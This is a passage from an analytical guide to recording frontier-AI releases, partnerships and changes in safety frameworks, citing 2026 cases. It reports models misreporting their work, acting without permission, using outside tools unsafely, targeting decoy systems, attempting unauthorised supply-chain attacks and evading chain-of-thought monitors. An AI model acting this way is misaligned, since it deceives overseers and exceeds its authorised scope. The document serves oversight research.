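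Press reports are less reliable for details like these. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* dates the Critical announcement to 3 September, two days after it was made. OpenAI's own documents also differ from one another. OpenAI planted decoy targets around very hard hacking problems to test whether a model would attack systems outside its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests according to *Path to Astra* and 55.4% according to the system card. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for what seems to be the same evaluation. Different test settings may explain the gap, so a coder should store each number with its source document and settings.

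All three documents give Astra's own rate as zero. But Mint reports that in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out an unauthorised supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). These were different tests, so both results can be right. A record with only the developer's tests would make Astra look like simply an improvement.

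### GPT-6.1 Astra, a release that did not happen

On 28 September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped plans to release Astra's successor in October. A list of releases would not include this cancellation, so the event record needs an entry for it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Type and stage | Cancellation; the model had reached internal testing |
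| Planned / decided / announced | October 2026 / not disclosed / 28 September 2026 |
| Source | Interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain; rank 4, confirmed |
| Stated reason | More deceptive behaviour than GPT-6 Astra; exceeded its authorised scope |
| System card | Does not apply |
| Assumed direction of risk | Unclear |

A release record should describe the developer's stated reason in detail, not just label it. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests, and it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The fullest account of the interview, Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, adds that the model sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this may have been unsafe. The model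 had become better at finishing hard tasks instead of giving up, and Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within limits.

I expect coders to disagree on the direction field when a company announces that it is holding back an unsafe product. The decision shows restraint, but the announcement also reveals a more capable model that follows instructions less reliably.

 "Unclear" is the honest entry.

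After cancelling the release, OpenAI planned to keep refining the model for later versions, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain told CNBC, as quoted in Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, that the company has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. The cancellation therefore doesn't show whether staff kept using the model.

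A model's name can also mislead. OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, the day after the cancellation became public, and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. A record that treated "GPT-6.1" as one product would show it as cancelled and released within two days.

On 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. The system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. This resembles one of the faults that led to the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. A cancelled model usually has no system card,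 so outsiders can seldom check how far its successor fixed the problem.

### How existing lists choose releases

A count of releases can depend more on which ones qualify than on what developers do. From 1 September to 17 November 2026, OpenAI released two models that were each its most capable public model at the time. It made five launch announcements for general-purpose language models, covering seven newly named models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) documents a 7 October update that changed two models but kept their names, and including those updated versions raises the count to nine. All four figures exclude image generators and specialised models such as GPT-6 Cyber, some of which appear in OpenAI's list of releases.

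Epoch AI, a research institute with a large public database of models, labels a model "notable" if it passes any of several tests, such as a record score on a recognised benchmark, many citations or wide use. This suits the study of the field's history, but is less suited to early warning because citations and users take time to accumulate. A model may qualify a year after its release, so the count of notable models for the latest quarter can be low at first and rise later.

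Economists choose which releases to count for other reasons. In the June 2026 version of their finance paper, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski count 29 releases by five "frontier" providers, which don't include xAI, and 36 by others. If the release calendar covers the same 28 months as the paper's usage data, that makes about three frontier releases a quarter and seven releases in total. Moving xAI into the frontier group would raise the frontier rate even with no new models.

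The split does serve the paper's purpose. In the September version, Borri and colleagues find that shares in companies with high exposure to AI use beat those with low exposure by 1.7% over the five days around a frontier release, and that the response to other releases was weaker. But investors' reactions measure commercial importance, and a cheap open-weight model could matter a great deal for misuse without moving share prices much.

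A list of harms can also include releases. OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) is an entry in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards, although it reports no actual harm from the launch. Treating the monitor's total as a count of accidents would make accidents appear to rise whenever a developer launches a powerful model.

For early warning, the record should include every new model or update from the listed developers once it reaches limited preview or a later stage, with a field showing whether it is the developer's most capable public model. Users can then filter the releases themselves and state the filter they used alongside any count they publish.

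### Which details bear on risk

A detail of a release is less informative if the company would have had a commercial reason for it anyway. OpenAI's Critical classification of Astra is more informative than a claim that the model is the world's best, because OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, which frustrates customers. But the classification is not entirely against OpenAI's interest, because a reputation for hacking skill also advertises the model, and OpenAI uses the launch page to promote Astra's perfect score on a test of exploit-building.

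A classification is most informative when it changes. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and announced its first Critical model about seven months later. Critical is the framework's highest level, so the label can't show any further increase in capability. The two GPT-6.2 models, for example, are OpenAI's most capable releases for cybersecurity but have the same label as GPT-6 Astra.

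A record of version names alone can miss changes in capability and price. GPT-6.2 Astra, despite a name that suggests a minor update, was the first model OpenAI released that met the High threshold for AI self-improvement, the framework's category for models that could speed up AI research. (The wording leaves open whether an internal model met it earlier.) GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as a model for everyday work, meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. *GPT-6 Astra* (Willison, 2026), published on that model's launch day, gives its API price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, tokens being the fragments of text a model processes. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 and $10. Within 75 days of GPT-6 Astra's launch, OpenAI was selling a model with Critical-level capability at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price, with restrictions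 on its use.

Limited access is harder to interpret, because a developer may limit a launch when the model is dangerous, when it lacks computing power, or when it wants scarcity to attract attention. Outsiders learn little from a waiting list for the whole product, but more from a limit on a particular capability for which the company gives a safety reason, as OpenAI did for Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions.

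Regressions that a developer reports in its own model may be the most valuable detail to record. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. OpenAI reported in the Astra card that this monitoring was less reliable than it had been with GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to. The GPT-6.2 card reports a further decline in some tests. Two consecutive cards showing a decline are better evidence than either alone, although both rely on the developer's own tests.

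A release record does not need a field for launch-day rhetoric. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, believes the company has reached artificial general intelligence but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Two other facts in the article do belong in the record: Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips, and it was the company's first model for which other models played a significant part in supervising training.

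### Late and missing system cards

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, Google's name for a system card, on 16 April, 22 days later. A Google executive told the news site TechCrunch that the company considered the first version experimental. That April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and a spokesperson explained that it was not a frontier model. (xAI's Grok 4 also launched without a card that July.)

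Both explanations are reasonable up to a point. A full card for every minor model would take up testers' time and give readers too much to read. But the company itself decides what counts as "experimental" or "frontier", and the public can use the model either way. The coder should therefore count the days from first customer access, whatever the company calls that stage, and record the company's explanation in a separate field. A missing card is worth following up for a developer's most capable model, but probably means little for a small, cheap one.

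OpenAI's recent launches leave less delay to measure between a model's release and its card. OpenAI published one card for the limited preview of GPT-5.6 and another for the general release, and it published the cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 on launch day. California's transparency rule should make delays of several weeks rarer and more informative.

Publishing a model's card on launch day still gives outsiders no time to object. Astra's card runs to more than 70 pages, and customers had access to the model before anyone outside the company could reasonably have read it. The card also came at least 27 days after the model was active inside the company. The record should include both the time from internal activity to the card and the time from the card to customer access, because a model can cause harm inside the company before it has any customers.

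## Recording partnerships

Outsiders can test a released model but can seldom read the contract behind a partnership. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that this is true even of agreements that let outsiders inspect a developer. A coder can still record what an agreement changes, how that could affect risk, and how far the parties have carried it out.

### Seven types of agreement

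| Code | The agreement... | How risk could rise | How risk could fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and investment | gives the developer money, chips or cloud capacity | Faster training; pressure to release products and repay investors | More capacity for safety tests; less need to rush a product out |
| Distribution | lets another organisation supply the model to its own users | More people can misuse the model, and the developer sees less of what they do | The distributor screens customers and reports misuse |
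| Acquisition | transfers control of a company | The buyer drops the acquired company's safety promises | A poorly protected model comes under stricter security |
| Defence and intelligence | supplies armed forces, intelligence agencies or their contractors | Errors can kill, and secrecy prevents outside scrutiny | Stricter security; better defence against attacks |
| Government testing | lets a public institute test models | The company presents a shallow test as approval | Testers find a danger before release |
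| Outside evaluator | gives a private body non-public access | An evaluator that depends on the company softens its findings | The evaluator publishes what the company would not |
| Information sharing | sets up an exchange of warnings between developers | Companies cite their membership instead of acting | One company's discovery lets the others fix the same flaw |

An agreement gets a code for each test it passes, but is counted only once. In November 2024, for example, Anthropic agreed with Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Amazon's cloud business to supply Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies. This agreement gets both the distribution and defence codes. It would also get the compute code if Amazon had given Anthropic extra computing capacity, but hosting Claude for customers doesn't show that it did.

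The coder should write down the mechanism before choosing a direction. For example, the chips from a compute deal can train the next model sooner or run more safety tests, and announcements rarely give the split between the two. When the split is missing, the coder should record both mechanisms, mark the direction "unclear", and note what evidence would settle it, such as the share of computing power that goes to safety work.

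Military use of a model doesn't prove that its developer has a military partner. The Future of Life Institute lists a vehicle that the Chinese state-owned company Norinco unveiled in February 2025, which ran on DeepSeek's AI. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so Norinco may not have needed an agreement to use them. An American official has claimed that DeepSeek gave China's military further access. That would be an arrangement between them, so the claim should be recorded as unconfirmed. The Institute also lists a $500 million Pentagon contract under Meta, but the contract went to Scale AI. Meta is an investor in Scale, so the contract shouldn't count as Meta's own.

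### From announcement to use

The stages of an agreement, like those of a release, each need their own evidence.

- **Announced:** at least one party says publicly that an agreement exists. If it has only promised to make one, the entry is "planned".
- **Signed:** the contract, a filing, an award notice or statements from both sides show that they have agreed terms.
- **In force:** a start date in the contract, or an act such as giving testers their accounts, shows that the terms apply.
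- **Used:** there is a result of work under the agreement, such as a test report or a model running on the customer's network.
- **Ended:** the contract has expired, a party has withdrawn, or a new contract has replaced it. Silence isn't enough.

The end of an agreement can be hard to date. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to accept "any lawful use" of its models, because it wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk in March and gave commanders 180 days to remove its products. Yet the Future of Life Institute cites an April report that the National Security Agency, which is part of the same department, was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The coder should therefore name the agency rather than "the US government",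 and should not treat an order to remove a product as evidence that it has been removed.

The Institute's entry for OpenAI lists a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025 and an award with the same ceiling in July. These may be one award that the two sides announced separately, so a coder should compare the contract numbers before entering $400 million. The ceiling is also only the most the Pentagon could spend.

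Membership of an information-sharing body shows only that a company has a channel for sharing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an agreement under which developers can exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* announces that member firms "have successfully shared" such information, but gives no counts, dates or names of firms. The agreement as a whole can therefore be recorded as "used", based on the Forum's word, but no particular member can be recorded as having used it, because two companies could have done all the sharing. Some secrecy is necessary because a list of working attacks would help attackers, but an annual count for each company would reveal much less.

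OpenAI and Anthropic left better evidence in August 2025, when they tested each other's models and published the results. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, Anthropic found some concerning behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. The article also reports that OpenAI found Claude 4 models did less well on some tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Anyone can see from the published results who shared what, but this was a single exchange and the companies chose what to publish.

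### What competition authorities found in the contracts

Regulators can demand contracts that companies won't publish. In January 2024 the FTC, the American competition and consumer regulator, sent orders to the companies involved in Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and in Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. It asked for the agreements and for information on oversight rights and decisions about new releases. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes that the internal documents were more detailed than anything public.

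The FTC published the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report that takes no position on whether anyone broke the law. The FTC's summary lists equity and revenue-sharing rights, billions of dollars in cloud commitments, and some rights to consultation, control and exclusivity. Each of these terms can affect risk in ways the headline sum doesn't show.

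**Exclusivity.** Thurrott's *FTC Warns on Big Tech Partnerships with AI Startups* reports that OpenAI had to use Microsoft's Azure as its "exclusive cloud provider". A developer tied to one supplier can expand its training only as fast as that supplier adds capacity. Days after the FTC report came out, Microsoft announced that it would instead have a right of first refusal on new capacity, so a coder working from the report alone would have recorded an outdated term.

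According to Tech Monitor, developers had to spend much of the money that cloud companies invested in them on those companies' own clouds. Suppose an investor puts in $4 billion and the developer must spend $3 billion of it on the investor's cloud. A record that adds the investment to the cloud contract shows $7 billion of deals, but the developer received $4 billion and can spend only $1 billion of it freely.

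**Governance rights.** An investor with a right to be consulted could press for an earlier release or object to a reckless one. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined the same three partnerships under its merger rules and did not open an in-depth investigation into any of them. But in March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019, though not control. A coder who recorded only "no investigation" would miss this more useful finding.

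The codebook should therefore have separate fields for exclusivity, minimum spending and governance rights, with "not disclosed" as the usual entry.

### A testing agreement and a defence agreement

Both examples below involve OpenAI and the US government, so the difference between them comes from the agreements rather than from how open the parties generally are.

| Field | Testing agreement | Defence agreement |
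|---|---|---|
| Other party | US AI Safety Institute, renamed in 2025 | US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War |
| Codes | Government testing | Defence and intelligence |
| Announced | 29 August 2024 | 28 February 2026 |
| Signed | By the announcement; exact day not disclosed | Deal struck by the announcement; amended soon afterwards |
| In force | By December 2024 | Not disclosed |
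| Used | Yes: published tests of OpenAI's o1 model, December 2024 | No confirmed use in evidence up to 3 June 2026 |
| Ended | No evidence | No evidence |
| Known terms | Access to major new models before and after release | Use on classified networks; limits on domestic surveillance |
| Unknown terms | Length of tests; rules on publication | Price; who checks how the military uses the model |
| Route to higher risk | A short test makes a model look safer than it is | Errors or misuse that outsiders cannot see |
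| Route to lower risk | Testers find flaws that OpenAI missed | OpenAI keeps its safeguards on and can update the model |
| Assumed direction | Down, with low confidence | Unclear |

There is evidence for the testing agreement beyond the announcement. The American institute and its British counterpart tested o1 together and published their findings. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with both institutes and given outside assessors both early versions and final candidates of its o3 model. In 2025 the American testers also found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and OpenAI reported that it had fixed them within one business day. This is the main reason for the entry "down".

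Confidence stays low because the agreement is voluntary and no public term lets the institute delay a release. By its own account, OpenAI had let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, so the agreement didn't introduce the practice. A system card that only names a government institute as a tester isn't much evidence of safety, so the coder should also record whether the company changed anything after the test.

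OpenAI and the Pentagon changed the defence agreement within days, after public criticism, adding that the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Future of Life Institute also quotes OpenAI's broader statement that its tools "will not be used" for this purpose. The word "intentionally" could matter a great deal in a dispute, so the record should include both sentences and note which one comes from the contract.

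On 1 May 2026 OpenAI and seven other companies formalised agreements to put their models on classified networks "for lawful operational use". The May agreement might replace the February deal or extend it. Until a document shows which, the coder should link the two events but not merge them.

OpenAI says it relies on its own safety systems, on running the model only in the cloud and on the contract's wording to prevent use in autonomous weapons. Cloud hosting gives a developer more control than handing over the weights, but it doesn't guarantee that the developer knows what the customer is doing. When journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about his company's possible role in a strike on a school in Iran, he conceded that he didn't know how the military had used its system. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied involvement. For a classified agreement, "used: not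 disclosed" may be the correct entry for years.

### Did four companies reverse bans on military use?

The companies' own policies only partly support the Future of Life Institute's finding that four of them retreated from bans on military work.

OpenAI's usage policy listed "military and warfare" among prohibited uses until January 2024, when the company deleted the phrase but kept a rule against using its tools to develop or use weapons. Meta's policy for its Llama models also barred military use. Meta made an exception for the American government, its contractors and four close allies in November 2024 and added more allies in September 2025, but kept the ban for everyone else.

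Google's 2018 principles were narrower than a military ban. They ruled out weapons and some surveillance, but the announcement also said that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. When the company deleted its list of prohibited applications in February 2025, it gave up a promise about weapons and surveillance. (DeepMind's terms of sale to Google in 2014 did reportedly rule out military use of its technology.)

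The finding is weakest for Anthropic. The Institute's own entry on the company starts with the Palantir agreement and cites no earlier ban. Anthropic's usage policy restricted the design and use of weapons, and in June 2024 the company announced exceptions for selected government agencies, for example to analyse foreign intelligence. "Restriction loosened by exception" would be a more accurate entry than "ban reversed".

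These policy changes gave observers different amounts of warning about partnerships. OpenAI deleted its ban almost eleven months before it announced a counter-drone partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, although it had begun work on cybersecurity tools with the Defense Department early in 2024. Meta named Lockheed Martin and other launch partners when it announced its exception, so an observer waiting for the policy to change would have had no advance warning.

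### The pledges to embed outside evaluators

In September 2026, after AI agents from both companies had broken into other organisations' systems, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "employee-like access". Later that month, six companies signed a White House accord that includes a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). The accord's promise is easier to keep, because a company could satisfy it without giving anyone employee-like access, so the record should track the two promises separately.

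By late November both companies had partners, but only one of the new arrangements had clearly produced a published assessment.

| Developer and evaluator | Work or access | Latest stage with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Six staff with office space, company hardware and internal systems | Used: assessment of 5 November |
| Anthropic, SecureBio | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | In force: review under way |
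| Anthropic, Accenture | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Announced |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Signed: reports to come |
| OpenAI, METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Signed: reports to come |
| OpenAI, Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Signed: reports to come |
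| OpenAI, Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Signed: findings to come |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's access had begun. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. SecureBio, by contrast, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A record that lists both as "outside evaluators" therefore also needs a field for publication rights.

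The first assessment shows how much those rights matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers, which is plausible, and withholding them could itself reduce risk. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know that something is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it.

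An evaluator can be critical without being embedded. In May, before the pledges, METR (2026) reviewed the AI research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. An analyst should compare later assessments with this one, rather than with no scrutiny, to judge what embedding adds.

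OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes access to unfinished models, source code, monitoring systems and the like, depending on what each assessment needs. This is more access than outsiders usually get, but less than employees have. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for these assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen access over time.

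thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge, and notes that OpenAI linked it to the White House accord without mentioning that pledge. The criticism seems right on the evidence so far. The coder should enter the pledge as partly carried out and check again when the first phase ends, since Apollo's team is due to stay for four months.

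A partnership record also needs a field for payment. Anthropic is funding Accenture's evaluation directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic's money, but it could still lose a partner if its report is unfavourable.

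Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which depend partly on how far an auditor must rely on the company's own statements. They put the best practice of January 2026 at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. The co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who would gain work from more auditing. A coder shouldn't assign a level from an announcement, because only the evaluator's report shows what it was able to check.

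Apollo's terms show what to look for when OpenAI's first reports arrive. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Each refusal Apollo discloses deserves its own entry in the record, even though outsiders won't know what the employee said.

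## Recording safety commitments and changes in their wording

Safety frameworks are easier to study than contracts because developers publish them, so a coder can compare two versions word by word. Deciding what to compare is harder because a framework mixes promises with explanations and aspirations, and a single revision can change dozens of promises at once.

### Splitting a framework into commitments

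Each commitment should have its own entry. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) uses a broad test for identifying commitments that works well. A sentence contains a commitment if its subject is the developer and it either has a verb of commitment, even one as weak as "may", or describes a standing practice ("we test every model"). This excludes definitions, descriptions of risk, other people's duties and past test results.

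Each commitment then gets five fields: the actor, the action, the trigger, the deadline and any exception. One sentence can contain several commitments. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) covers staff reports that the company has breached the policy. When Anthropic finds that such a report is substantiated and the safety risk is material, it "will promptly notify the Board" and "may provide public notice".

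| Field | First commitment | Second commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Action | Notify the board | Tell the public |
| Trigger | Anthropic finds the report substantiated and the risk material | The same |
| Deadline | "Promptly" | None |
| Exception | None stated | None needed, since "may" leaves Anthropic free not to act |

Outsiders can't check either commitment, because the first is carried out in private and no action could violate the second. They can check Anthropic's promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months by looking at the publication dates. Anthropic also promises to publish a discussion of an internal model within 30 days of determining that it could pose significantly more risk than the public ones, but outsiders can check that deadline only if they know when Anthropic made the determination.

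Small changes in wording can have the same effect. The invented Developer A from the sample record had promised that an outside body would test each model before release. The table gives three versions of that promise.

| Wording | What would break the promise | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| "We **will** have an outside body test each model before release" | One release without a test | Whether every release has a test by a named outsider |
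| "We **may consider** having an outside body test each model before release" | Nothing | Nothing, since the company could test every model or none |
| "We will have an outside body test each model before release, **as appropriate**" | Skipping a test that the company itself thought appropriate | Whether the company published its criteria and followed them |

Zhu ranks verbs by strength in four levels. "Must", "will" and plain statements of practice are at the top, followed by "intend" and "aim", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend". The codebook also needs a separate field for discretion, because adding "as appropriate" to a "will" commitment lets the company decide when it applies without changing the verb. It needs a rule for lists too. Zhu treats a list after "including" as part of the promise, so dropping an item counts as a change, but treats a list after "such as" as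 only examples.

### Following a framework from one version to the next

Zhu's method for comparing versions has five steps that any monitor could copy.

1. **List the versions.** Start with the developer's framework page, then its announcements, then the Internet Archive's dated copies. The Midas Project's AI Policy Watchtower, which logs edits to AI companies' policies, can help find candidates, but Zhu never relied on a tracker alone or assumed that a gap in the numbering meant a missing version.
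2. **Store each text.** Keep the original file, a plain-text copy and a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it.
3. **Align the commitments.** For each commitment in the old version, find the passage in the new one that covers the same subject, wherever it now stands. Then search the new version for commitments with no predecessor.
4. **Code each change** with the categories in the table below.
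5. **Compare the result with the developer's own account**, such as a changelog or announcement. Would someone who read only the account know that this commitment had changed, and in which direction?

| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Binds the developer more | Invented: "aim to test" becomes "will test" |
| Weaker | Binds the developer less | Microsoft will discuss improvements to its framework at least every twelve months, no longer every six |
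| Clarified | New words, same duty | A developer renumbers its capability levels |
| Moved | Survives only in another document or among non-binding recommendations | Anthropic's plans for security audits |
| Removed | Has no counterpart in the new version | Anthropic's promise to delete a model's weights if it could not secure them |
| Added | Has no predecessor | Anthropic's Risk Reports |

The second step matters even when the version number stays the same. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without changing that number. Most of the differences were trivial, but in early 2025 Meta deleted words that had extended its framework to models matching the most advanced ones. After that, the framework covered only models that exceeded them.

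Coders also have to read the whole sentence. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds had covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, "e.g. 2x". In September 2025 the company changed this to "has been used" and removed the figure, and its announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened". Zhu coded the new text as weaker because the figure had gone. That reason is debatable, since the codebook treats "e.g." as introducing an illustration. The missing "can" is a stronger reason, because a model able to speed up research no longer reaches the threshold until someone has used it to do so.

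### How much of a revision developers disclose

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, set out to measure what share of changes to safety frameworks a reader could learn about from the developer's own account. The collection contains 43 framework files and nine related documents from the twelve developers that published a framework after the Seoul summit. It lacks three versions that Zhu knew of but could not retrieve. Seven developers had issued at least two labelled versions, which gave Zhu 19 revisions to study.

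Five of the 19 revisions, all Anthropic's, came with a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Zhu counted these as fully disclosed, then traced 710 commitments through twelve of the other revisions. Eight of the twelve had a changelog or announcement, and the remaining four, all by xAI, had no account of the changes. A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger, actor, strength, disclosure or consequences.

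The eight revisions that came with an account of the changes contained 392 material changes. Developers fully announced 140 of them (36%), partly announced 134 (34%) and left out 118 (30%). Some partial announcements, for example, named a group of commitments without giving the direction of the change. Zhu's headline figure of 64% combines the partly announced changes with those left out.

| Revision | Account | Material changes | Not fully announced | Left out entirely |
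|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | Changelog | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Announcement | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | Changelog | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Announcement | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | Changelog | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | Changelog | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | Changelog | 21 | 86% | 62% |
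| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Announcement | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | None | 88 | No rate | No rate |

Microsoft has the highest rate of incomplete disclosure, but this is based on only 21 changes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 95%. xAI has no rate because it published nothing to compare with the texts, which makes it look better than it should in any ranking. If its 88 changes were counted as left out, the overall share of changes left out would rise from 30% to 43%.

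Zhu also reports that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. With those included, the share is 48%, so it would be wrong to conclude that three-quarters of everything developers changed was a loosening. (New promises can of course be less important than the ones they join.)

Developers failed to fully announce 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings, but they omitted similar shares entirely, 33% and 30%. They seem to mention weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but more vaguely. Zhu doesn't infer intent. People who write changelogs may describe the new measures they are proud of and may not notice every other clause that changed.

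The coding is the weakest part of the study. A Claude model made the first pass. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted the rest after checking a sample of 45. Zhu re-examined 249 entries after repeated runs of the model produced results that differed from some of the codes. This and a further review cut the share left out entirely from 53% to 30%, but the share not fully announced fell only from 67% to 64%. The 64% figure is therefore more stable, although coders disagreed most about the line between full and partial announcement.

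Zhu wrote the coding rules, and no other person coded the texts independently. All the model coders were Anthropic models, and Anthropic's two revisions account for 42% of the changes in the main result. There is no sign that the models favoured the company, but it would be worth repeating the coding with people or another developer's model. Zhu also had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether 64% is high for documents of this kind.

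Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it keeps for legal purposes, shows why a changelog alone is not enough disclosure. The July 2026 version lists four versions since December 2025, with a note on each change. Zhu found that the three earlier texts were no longer on the site that hosts the framework. According to one note, Anthropic revised its risk tiers in all four categories in March "to better align with our evolving threat models". Without the earlier texts, a reader cannot tell whether the tiers became stricter or looser, but a monitor that saved each version on the day it appeared could compare them.

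California requires a developer to justify a material change to its safety framework, and the EU's Code of Practice asks for a changelog on how and why the framework changed, but neither requires a list of every commitment affected. Zhu proposes such a list, with the direction of each change. A redline would satisfy the proposal, but readers would still have to work out which edits matter.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

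On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, the largest revision since 2024. Anthropic's policy page has redlines for version 2.2 and for the versions after 3.0, but none for 3.0, so a coder has to align versions 2.2 and 3.0 by hand.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop criminals, terrorists and most other attackers from stealing a model's weights. The table compares the training pause in version 2.2 with its closest counterpart in version 3.0.

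| Field | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Action | Pause training | Delay development and deployment "as needed" |
| Trigger | A model in training is at least as capable as one that requires ASL-3 security, and that security isn't in place | Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
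| End of the pause | Anthropic has met the standard and established that it is sufficient | Anthropic has the argument, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Exception | A competitor is about to pass the threshold without equivalent safeguards | None needed, since the duty ends with the lead |

A model is "highly capable" if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.0 contains a second promise to delay. If every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match their protections and hold back its own models until it has done so.

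The right code is "weaker, announced", though how much weaker is less clear. Anthropic had put its ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025, so the old clause in the table probably no longer restricted much. The loss of the general promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards was greater, because that promise would have applied at higher levels.

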